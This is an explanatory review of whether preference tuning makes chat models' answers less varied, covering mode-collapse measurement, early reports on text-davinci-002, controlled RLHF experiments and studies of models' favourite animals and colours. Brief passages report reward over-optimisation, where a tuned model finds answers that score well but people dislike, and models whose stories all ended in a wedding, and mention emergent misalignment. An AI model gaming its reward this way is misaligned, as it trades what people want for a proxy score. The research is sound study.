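# Whether preference tuning makes chat models' answers less varied in exchange for helpfulness and consistency

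## How chat models are trained and how variety in their answers is measured

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers apply it to models that can already predict text, and it is a large part of what turns them into chat models that answer a question and then stop. It also seems to make their answers less varied. Many studies have found that chat models give a narrower range of answers than the models they were trained from, even to open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers. For example, a chat model asked fifty times for a metaphor about time will mostly compare it to a river. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few modal (most frequent) answers.

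How bad a loss of variety is depends on what is gained in return, which is usually said to be helpfulness and consistency. Both terms need to be defined before an experiment can test for them, because one kind of consistency is the same thing as reduced variety.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt x therefore fixes a distribution over answers y, written π(y|x), and asking the same question again means drawing from that distribution again.

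Whoever runs the model can reshape the distribution at the moment of drawing. The main control is temperature, T. The model's raw output is a score z for each token, and the probability of token i is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1, the token probabilities stay as training left them. Lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely, and as T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 1. Higher values make the probabilities more even, and if T is high enough, the text stops making sense. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

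Studies of diversity use different values for these settings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended queries to dozens of models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and ran a further test at temperature 2.0 with a different filter on unlikely tokens. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for every model so that they could compare them under the same settings, although the recommended temperature for their base model was 1.0. Using the same settings makes their models comparable with each other, but doesn't make their diversity figures comparable with those from other studies.

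### From base model to chat model

Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline for an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Some of the variety in a base model's output is irrelevant text like this, and losing it would do no harm.

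Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The same next-token training continues on example answers, and the model learns to imitate them by answering questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

Then comes preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score r(x, y). They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the judgement:

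P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Once the reward model is trained, the chat model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

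The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, though, and with enough training a chat model will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model it started as. The full objective is to choose the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the tuned model's distance from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to gain reward. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation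 and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.05, following earlier work on summarisation. The objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for several explanations of the narrowing. No term in the objective rewards variety itself. The penalty only helps preserve the variety the reference model already had, and β determines how strongly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but does not use a separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

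Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can verify, such as mathematics problems and programs, without using human preferences. DeepSeek's R1 made this popular in 2025. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty at this stage, partly because a verified answer is harder to exploit than a reward model's score. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate models for different skills and then merging them into one through further training.

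The training stages that follow the base model are together called post-training. Any of these stages can make the finished chat model differ from its base model, so attributing a difference to preference tuning requires comparing copies of the model saved between stages, not just the base and finished models.

### Three places to look for variety

Per-prompt diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same question many times. Kirk and colleagues measured it by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 inputs, scoring the diversity of each set of 16, and averaging the 500 scores. Across-prompt diversity is how much answers differ from one question to another. To measure it, they took one answer per input and scored all 500 as a single set. The two measures can differ. For example, a model that always names the same favourite animal and the same favourite colour has no per-prompt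 diversity on those questions, but its answers to the two questions still differ from each other. A model that opens every reply with the same cheerful sentence loses some across-prompt diversity, even if the rest of each reply varies.

Convergence across models means that different models give the same answer to the same question. Jiang and colleagues treat it separately from repetition within one model. When models converge, a person who asks five of them for ideas may get the same idea from all five.

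Variety can also be measured either in a model's next-token predictions or in its whole outputs. These can differ because a model can spread its probability over many next words and still make the same point in every answer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

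### Measuring it

When answers are short, variety can be measured by counting how often each one occurs. If answer i has probability p_i, the Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one answer always comes up and grows as the probabilities even out. Its exponential, e^H, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same entropy. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, use it to count the things that models compare time to. They caution that an effective number near two can come from two equally popular answers, or from one dominant answer with a long tail of rare ones. The share of the most common answer distinguishes these cases, so the two figures are best reported together.

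Essays and stories almost never repeat word for word, so longer answers need some proxy for sameness. Three are standard:

- **Distinct word sequences.** Count the different runs of one to five tokens in a set of answers, with a correction for length, since longer texts contain more of them by chance. This picks up variety of wording.
- **Embedding distance.** A separate model turns each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. The Vendi Score uses the same similarities to produce an effective number, which for 16 answers runs from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated).
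- **Contradiction between answers.** A classifier estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, 0 means that the answers imply each other, 1 that they are neutral, and anything higher that contradictions outweigh agreements.

Different measures of variety can give opposite results. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the base model of Olmo 3, an open model family, with stories from the finished version that reasons before it answers. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. A claim that diversity rose or fell is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

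Embedding similarity is also hard to interpret without a fair baseline, which has to come from answers to the same prompt because they share a topic and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a model's answers to one prompt typically had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole pool. But when Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, they still found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20% and 32% of pairs above 0.8.

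### Measuring helpfulness

The usual measure of helpfulness is the win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to another answer to the same prompt. The other answer may come from another model or be a fixed reference. The judge is often a language model, because people are slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each model's output with a reference answer, after checking that its judgments were a good proxy for human ones.

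Win rates don't measure variety. The judge compares one answer from each model, so a model that gives everyone the same excellent story scores as well as one with a hundred excellent stories. The finished Olmo 3 models beat their base model more than 97% of the time on stories, in the same experiment in which the stories became more alike. A higher win rate is evidence of better answers by the judge's standards, but it is also an expected result of preference tuning, which trains for something very close to it.

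### Four animals

Suppose a model, when asked for its favourite animal, gives one of four answers. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Octopus | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.30 | 0.49 |

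The octopus now turns up once in a hundred tries instead of once in ten, though the animals' ranking is the same and all of them can still appear. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 0.18, so at β = 0.05 the penalty for the whole shift is less than 0.01 points of reward.

The last row is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30 before tuning and 0.49 after. It measures repeat consistency, which means giving the same answer when the identical question comes again. One minus that figure is the chance that two samples differ, a good measure of per-prompt diversity, and it falls from 0.70 to 0.51. Because the two figures always add up to one, the trade-off between variety and repeat consistency is true by definition and needs no experiment to confirm it. The effective number describes the same spread but gives rare answers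 more weight, so it does not mirror repeat consistency exactly.

Repeat consistency can also be increased without training. If each animal is a single token, sampling the untuned model at a temperature of one third gives exactly the values in the right-hand column.

Rewording consistency means giving the same answer when the wording, order or setting of a question changes, and it is what people generally want when they ask for a reliable model. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, puts sameness and variety at opposite ends of one axis and argues that the better end depends on the task. Brainstorming calls for variety, while safety calls for a model that keeps to its constraints however people prompt it. The safety requirement concerns rewording consistency, which the table does not measure. If a slight change of phrasing reversed the tuned model's ranking, so that the octopus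 got 0.64 and the dog 0.01, two answers to the same phrasing would still match 49% of the time, but answers to the two different phrasings would match only about 6% of the time. For an untuned model whose probabilities don't change with the phrasing, answers across the two phrasings would match 30% of the time.

The table also shows nothing about helpfulness, since "dog" is no better an answer than "octopus". Only measurement can show whether tuning makes answers more helpful or more consistent when a question is reworded.

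## The first reports of repeated answers and the first controlled experiment

In November 2022 janus (2022), a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described in *Mysteries of mode collapse* how little OpenAI's text-davinci-002 varied its answers. The post compared this model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with davinci, a base model. It also did much to spread the term "mode collapse" among people who study language models. The term came from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model with a similar fault.

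The simplest demonstration used the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, davinci's replies varied widely, while text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. Text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?", with a different noun. Most tokens in these replies had very high probabilities, often above 99%. If every token in a fifty-token reply has a probability of 99%, the model will produce that exact reply about 60% of the time.

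At first janus suspected overfitting. OpenAI's training examples might have included many tactful answers to controversial questions, and a question about bugs might have looked similar. A second example, the opening of a "greentext" (a short first-person story in the style of the forum 4chan), counted against this. The narrator was a lawyer whom a Google chatbot had hired, and in almost every continuation the lawyer left just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training data can't have contained many stories like that, so janus concluded that the narrowing spread to kinds of text the training had not covered.

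Requests for random numbers gave a cleaner test, because an even spread is arguably the right answer. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight excess on 42. Text-davinci-002 gave 97 far more probability than any other number. Under other phrasings, its top number was usually 97, 33 or 42 and got between about 10% and 70% of the probability. A small change of phrasing usually left the top number in place and sometimes reshuffled the rest. But when janus presented the request as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did, so the training had not removed the model's ability to spread probability evenly.

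Some readers suggested that tuning had the same effect as lowering the temperature, as in the favourite-animal example, where sampling at a temperature of one third reproduced the effect of tuning exactly. janus tested this by raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the replies soon broke down into nonsense, but they still followed the "no one answer" template until the first nonsense word. The top token was so much more probable than the rest that a temperature high enough to produce plausible alternatives produced absurd ones too.

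The replies also tended to return to the template after an interruption. In one trial, janus inserted a sentence about people who naively take shadows for substance, then let the model continue at temperature zero. The new text took the insertion into account but still ended with the original closing sentence, word for word. One of the later edits broke the pattern, and that reply concluded that bugs are probably real. janus called states like the template "attractors", a term from dynamical systems, because a text can reach them from many starting points. janus found no matching attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

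These demonstrations use prompts that janus picked, and they don't measure how often the effect occurs. Some prompts did not produce it. Questions and instructions, the formats closest to the model's training, produced it most reliably.

### The wrong cause

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within two weeks, janus had heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and published the correction separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The observations still stood, but they described a model trained with some other method. OpenAI had written only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. For months janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none had objected.

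In March 2023 Conjecture published a follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. By then OpenAI had explained that text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers, and had released text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The follow-up compared both with a base model. The RLHF model did not collapse on the random-number prompt that had produced 97. The base model had the lowest entropy of the three on another prompt, but that comparison was weak because text-davinci-002 seemed to put much of its probability on tokens that were not numbers in the range. No model was consistently the most varied over four prompts.

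Conjecture's researchers also gave the untuned model, davinci, a prefix of the greentext story and drew ten continuations at temperature 0.3. Someone left in six of them, and three fell into endless repetition. This shows that "the narrator leaves" is a likely continuation of that story even without tuning. It doesn't show that davinci is as narrow as text-davinci-002, because a temperature that low makes any model repeat itself.

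The original post also compared the two tuned models with the wrong base model. Readers of the follow-up pointed out that both were built on code-davinci-002, not davinci. janus had suspected this in a footnote to the original post, and added that code-davinci-002's random numbers usually looked like davinci's.

Conjecture's researchers also gave a reason to expect RLHF to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. RLHF includes a KL penalty, which limits how far entropy can fall below the reference model's, and supervised fine-tuning usually does not. They acknowledged contrary evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which came out while they were finishing. It showed that the RLHF version's probabilities were less well calibrated and lower in entropy than the base model's.

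One reader replied that Conjecture's researchers had measured the wrong thing, citing an anecdote from the original post that janus had heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. A story can reach a wedding in many ways, so the entropy of single tokens could look normal even though every story ended in the same place. The same reader reported that text-davinci-003 wrote a far narrower range of poems than text-davinci-002 and kept producing the same cheerful kind. Conjecture's researchers had tried comparing whole answers by their embeddings, but gave up because the embeddings of similar answers were far apart.

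By early 2023 there was good evidence that some tuned models repeated themselves, but not about which kind of training was responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI could compare two of its models and know that they differed in only one respect. RLHF could have shaped text-davinci-002 indirectly, because its training answers included samples from earlier models, some of which might have been through RLHF. Conjecture's researchers thought this unlikely, since text-davinci-003 didn't show the fault on the same prompts. To identify the cause, researchers had to train their own models from the same base, changing one step at a time.

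In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared the SFT version of Meta's chat model with successive RLHF versions on ten factual prompts and ten creative ones. They drew 25 answers to each prompt at a range of temperatures and measured how many word sequences the answers shared. Successive RLHF versions gave increasingly uniform answers to factual prompts, even at high temperatures. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still increased variety, much as it did in the SFT version. More uniform answers are an improvement when a question has one right answer. But the test used only twenty prompts, and measuring shared word sequences can't detect stories that differ only in wording.

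### A controlled comparison on summaries

Kirk and colleagues reported the first careful experiment later in 2023. They trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons in which paid annotators had picked the better of two summaries. They then trained the SFT model against that reward model to get the RLHF model. The SFT and RLHF models therefore share a base model, a task and a set of example summaries, and differ by a known training step.

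They added a third method, best-of-16, to find out which part of that step matters. The SFT model writes 16 summaries at temperature 0.7, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-16 and RLHF use the same reward model, but only RLHF changes the weights of the model that writes the summaries. A loss of variety with both methods would suggest that the reward model's scoring was the cause, while a loss with RLHF alone would suggest that the reinforcement learning was.

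To measure what RLHF gains, they tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For summaries, the unfamiliar inputs were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They also tested how well models followed general instructions, using models that another group had trained from the same LLaMA base. The unfamiliar inputs for this task came from AlpacaEval, which mixes instructions from other sources, and from a harder set in which each instruction contained several steps that built on one another.

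RLHF beat SFT on all of these tests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-16 did better still on summaries, but RLHF came first on instructions. When the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news, all three methods did worse by about the same amount, so RLHF's lead stayed about the same. The RLHF model's performance fell much less than the others' only on the multi-step instructions. On AlpacaEval, the scores against a reference answer dropped equally, although the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points.

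The quality gain on news articles appeared when GPT-4 judged the summaries but not when people did. Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on 25 inputs from each summary test set. For news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference summary 24% of the time and the SFT model's only 8% of the time, while people preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. For Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred each model's summary 40% of the time, while people preferred the RLHF model's 48% of the time and the SFT model's 40%. With so few inputs, these differences could be due to chance. On a much larger set of existing human comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, roughly 70% of the time for Reddit posts and 66% for news.

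The loss of variety was much clearer. The SFT and RLHF models each wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were far more alike than the SFT model's, in both word sequences and embeddings. The paper reports the LLaMA 7B results only as plots, where the RLHF model scores roughly half as high as the SFT model for distinct word sequences. It gives exact figures for a parallel experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older and weaker family of base models from Meta. Higher numbers mean more variety.

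| OPT model size (parameters) | Word sequences, per prompt: SFT | RLHF | Embedding distance, per prompt: SFT | RLHF | Embedding distance, across prompts: SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
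| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An embedding distance of 0.06 means that the 16 summaries were nearly identical. Larger models also lost variety, and the largest had the lowest per-prompt diversity scores. These losses are too large and too consistent across model sizes for noise or an unlucky choice of measure to explain. For this task and training recipe, RLHF made a model's answers to the same prompt much less varied than SFT alone did.

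### Where the difference shrank or disappeared

The two right-hand columns of the table show across-prompt diversity, where RLHF had a small effect. It lowered the embedding distance from 0.73 to 0.63 in the smallest OPT model and made no difference in the largest. With LLaMA 7B, Kirk and colleagues found a slight drop, which they took as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input. This evidence is thin because a summary has to follow its post, so even a model that strongly favours one style will write different things about different posts. The drop also vanished in the largest OPT model, so it may not matter much in practice.

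In the LLaMA experiment, best-of-16 answers were at least as varied across prompts as the SFT model's, on both word sequences and embeddings. Selection by the reward model therefore can't fully explain the drop in variety across prompts, and something about the reinforcement learning must contribute. In the OPT experiments, where the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries instead of 16, variety was slightly below SFT, at 0.71 or 0.72 on embeddings. The main per-prompt comparison, where the loss was large, included only SFT and RLHF, so the best-of-16 result helps explain only the smaller drop across prompts.

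The effect of RLHF on the third diversity measure, contradiction between answers, depended on the base model. The LLaMA models showed no meaningful difference, either per prompt or across prompts. On one plot their per-prompt scores all lie near 0.90 and differ by only a few thousandths. Sixteen summaries of one post should not contradict each other much anyway, because they describe the same facts. For the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, however, the per-prompt contradiction score fell from 0.06 with SFT to −1.54 with RLHF, and the smaller OPT models had similar drops. Such a drop would be expected if the answers were near-copies, since a sentence always implies itself.

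The RLHF and SFT models showed no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following, the task closest to what chat models do. Kirk and colleagues ran only initial experiments on this task, and they doubted their diversity measures, which suit texts of about a sentence rather than the much longer answers to instructions. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than SFT models, which distorts most diversity scores. Another possible reason is that the SFT model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which had itself been through RLHF. If RLHF had made that model's answers less varied, the SFT model would have picked this up, leaving little variety for RLHF to remove.

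The clear result therefore concerns summaries, which are not very open-ended. Kirk and colleagues note that variety matters less in a summarisation system than in a chatbot. They also did not measure the diversity of the untuned LLaMA model, so their experiment cannot show how much variety was lost at the SFT stage. Later studies examined this by comparing models stage by stage.

In their last test, Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with the weight of the KL penalty, β, set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. As β rose, quality generally fell, as they expected. Per-prompt diversity also fell, which was unexpected because a heavier penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Raising the penalty was therefore not a way to exchange some quality for variety.

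This is hard to reconcile with the training objective. As β grows without limit, the model that maximises the objective approaches the SFT model, with all its variety. The sweep suggests that training did not reach the model that maximises the objective, although Kirk and colleagues do not explain why. It also weakens Conjecture's argument that the KL penalty should protect RLHF models from collapse, because a penalty can limit the loss of entropy in theory and still fail to prevent a large loss in an actual training run.

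They were unsure whether the trade-off between quality and variety is fundamental. They guessed that there is a limit past which improving one means giving up some of the other, and that the methods of 2023 had not reached it. They suggested that developers might be better off stopping at SFT for tasks that need many different outputs, such as writing stories or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.

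### Five methods of preference tuning on unfamiliar text

Kirk and colleagues tried only one kind of preference tuning, RLHF with one reinforcement learning algorithm. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five kinds in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, using the same setting of Reddit posts and news articles. They applied the earlier diversity test to summaries from a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied question answering, safety and a second base model, but did not measure diversity in those cases.

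Three of the five methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, are offline, meaning that they learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO needs only single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one in a single stage. The other two methods, PPO and GRPO, are online, meaning that the model keeps writing new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Kirk and colleagues used PPO. GRPO scores each answer relative to a group of others written for the same prompt.

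With training data from Reddit only, the SFT model had the highest embedding distance, at 0.46, compared with 0.32 for ORPO and 0.24 for DPO. DPO and ORPO use neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model, so the loss of variety isn't limited to methods that do. DPO was less varied than SFT but won far more often against the reference summaries, with a win rate of 90% on Reddit posts and 58% on news, compared with 60% and 36% for SFT. ORPO did less well than DPO on news, with a win rate of 35% if SFT on the Reddit data came first and 48% if it didn't.

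PPO did not reproduce the pattern that Kirk and colleagues had found. It raised the win rate on news from 36% to 60%, but lowered it from 60% to 44% on Reddit posts, which it had trained on. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop partly to PPO's instability, which they say made the model forget some of what it had learned from SFT. GRPO avoided this drop, with win rates of 63% on Reddit and 59% on news.

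The greatest loss of variety came with a method called pseudo-labelling. For example, a developer may have plenty of news articles but no human judgements of their summaries. A larger teacher model writes a summary of each article, and training treats the teacher's summary as the preferred answer and the original summary as the rejected one. The developer then runs both SFT and preference tuning on this synthetic data. The method worked very well by the usual measure of quality, as the following win rates show.

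| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| DPO, Reddit data | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| DPO, teacher's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |
| GRPO, teacher's news summaries | 87.2% | 80.2% | 0.25 |

With the teacher's data, the offline methods had almost no variety of meaning left. Their word sequences also became less varied, and the score for this fell from 0.86 to 0.51. GRPO had a slightly higher win rate on news than DPO and about three times its embedding distance. PPO's embedding distance, 0.22, was also far higher than that of the offline methods. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that online methods keep more variety because they train on the model's own answers instead of the teacher's, with a KL penalty as an anchor, but they did not test this explanation separately.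 If it is right, the source of the training answers matters at least as much as the use of preferences.

The DPO model trained on the teacher's data opened its summaries of a food-trends piece, a travel article and a column about football technology with the same words, "The article discusses", and then covered what the author described or advised. About 10% of the summaries from models trained this way followed the full template, nearly the same as the teacher's own rate of 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% for human summaries and for those of models trained on the Reddit data. The models had learned the template from the teacher. Text-davinci-002 might have acquired its repeated answers in the same way, but in this experiment the researchers knew what the training data contained.

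A small amount of this data may be enough to change a model. When Karouzos and colleagues cut the synthetic data by 90%, the win rates on news hardly changed, and for SFT, KTO and ORPO they rose slightly. The judge, a small version of GPT-5, compared one summary at a time with a reference. Because each summary was fluent and well organised, the shared template didn't lower the models' scores.

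## Asking chat models for their favourite animal and other personal questions

A personal question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", leaves far more room for variety than a summary does. The question has no correct answer, so accuracy can't explain why a model keeps naming the same animal, or why two models agree. Most answers are one word, so they are easy to count. People's answers also vary, so the text that base models learn from contains many different favourites.

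Repetition by one chat model is only weak evidence of a fault, because a person asked repeatedly for their favourite animal should also name the same one each time. A base model's output reflects many writers, but a chat model is designed to answer as one character, so its answers to this question should vary little if that character has a settled taste. Agreement between models from different companies is harder to explain this way, because nothing requires their characters to share a favourite.

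### Octopuses, dolphins and dogs

In late 2025, for *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models from the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to name their favourite animal. He asked each model 113 times through its programming interface (API) and collected 2,486 answers. Octopuses made up 37% of the answers, dolphins 24%, dogs 12%, tigers 4.8%, elephants 3.5%, cats 3% and red pandas 2.3%. Only one answer was a giraffe, and no model named a horse, a rabbit, a bear or a shark.

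Four models gave some other response more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly refused to choose, Grok 3 almost always said tiger, Grok 4 Fast favoured red pandas and otters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured red pandas, axolotls and orcas. Grok 3 gave nearly all the tiger answers, which shows that pooled percentages can hide differences between models. An octopus share of 37% could mean that eight models always said octopus, which would be extreme repetition within some models, or that all 22 said it 37% of the time, which would be a milder shared preference.

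Harrington then replaced "favourite" with other words.

| Question | Answers | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal | 2,486 | Octopus 37%, dolphin 24%, dog 12% |
| Best animal | 1,701 | Dog 78% |
| Most wonderful animal | 3,402 | Dog, dolphin and octopus, with more rare animals than before |
| Greatest animal | 1,008 | Whale or blue whale over 40%, human 16% |
| Most likeable animal | 1,323 | Dog 94% |

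Harrington concluded that the models' preferences were largely consistent between prompts, which is generous, since the top answer changed from octopus to dog to whale. But "greatest" and "favourite" mean different things, so the changes don't show that the models are unreliable. He also tried versions that asked for an opinion, such as "What animal do you think is the greatest?" These brought the answers closer to those for the favourite animal. The share of answers naming dogs fell by an average of 14 percentage points, dolphins rose by 8, and octopuses rose by an average of 19 on three of the four questions. Whales almost disappeared from the answers about greatness.

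The models named dogs more often than cats on every question, by a median factor of 40. The gap was smallest for favourite animal, at 12% to 3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave most of the cat answers in the whole dataset. People also chose dogs more often than cats in the polls Harrington checked, but by a much smaller margin.

He thinks that training a friendly character also produces a character that likes friendly animals. Dogs are obedient and reliably friendly, and developers train chat models to be both. He compares this to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. To explain the octopus and the dolphin, he asked models what those animals are like, and they listed intelligence, curiosity, playfulness and creativity, which are roughly the traits developers aim for.

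The explanation is plausible but too flexible, because the models also described octopuses as loners and dolphins as social, so it would have fitted either a sociable or a solitary favourite. Harrington himself points out some counterevidence. On the favourite-animal question, seven models named cats more often than dogs and five did the reverse, although three of the seven did so by a single answer. If the lead for cats isn't noise, the other questions may favour dogs, as "most likeable" plausibly does.

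Readers of the post also tried Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One reader said its developers had used checkable tasks and the model's own critiques instead of RLHF. When asked the question on its own 20 times, the model named cats in 12 answers and dogs in 10, with two answers naming both. The reader then wrote the question as a line in a script and had the model write the reply. It chose cats in 17 of 20 answers when the character replying was called Kimi, and dogs in 18 of 20 when he was called Brad. Harrington tried the public Kimi website a few times and got octopuses.

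These samples are tiny, but a swing from 17 cats to 18 dogs is too large to be chance, and only the script around the question had changed. A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can have a similar effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct strongly prefers pandas under its default system prompt. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked models for their second-favourite animal first and found that the order of questions matters too. A favourite measured under one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

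### Favourite colours

In the last week of December 2024, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked a dozen chat models for their favourite colour, using more than twenty phrasings. The models had to answer with a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use for colours. There are about 16.8 million of these codes, but a few came up repeatedly. Blues were the most common, and the most common single code was indigo. The answers also varied by model. Llama 3.2 90B almost always chose black, an experimental Gemini model tended to choose teal and sea green, and Claude 3 Opus often chose pure blue.

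The contributor compared these answers with two surveys of people, which put blue at about 30%, purple at 15% and green at 10%, and thought the models' answers were similar but somewhat bluer. Another contributor disagreed, because people also chose pink, red, white or none of the listed colours, while the models rarely gave any of these. The data can't settle the disagreement, because the tester recorded each distinct colour only once per phrasing, however often it came up, and left out refusals. The surveys also offered people a short list of colour names, while the models could choose from millions of codes. Several of the repeated codes, including indigo and sea green, have official names in web standards, so they probably appear in training text far more often than codes for nearly identical shades.

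Newer models seem to favour blue as well. In Opper's *What is your favourite colour*, all six models, including GPT-5.4, picked blue from a list of eight colours. If each had a 30% chance of picking blue, like the people in the surveys, all six would do so less than once in a thousand tries. But each model voted only once, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro justified its choice by its branding and by search results about the colour of the sky.

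*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared five models from four companies and found that they shared some preferences but not others. They tended to prefer names and fictional city names with many vowels and soft sounds, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini clearly avoided multiples of ten when choosing between numbers.

### Questions that ask for advice

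A narrow range of answers does no harm when the question is about favourite colours, but it matters more when people ask about their own lives, because someone in a crisis and someone in denial may need opposite kinds of reply. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tested whether models vary their approach with the situation. They compared replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with the top-rated human comment on each of 1,280 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as marriage, debt, depression and infidelity.

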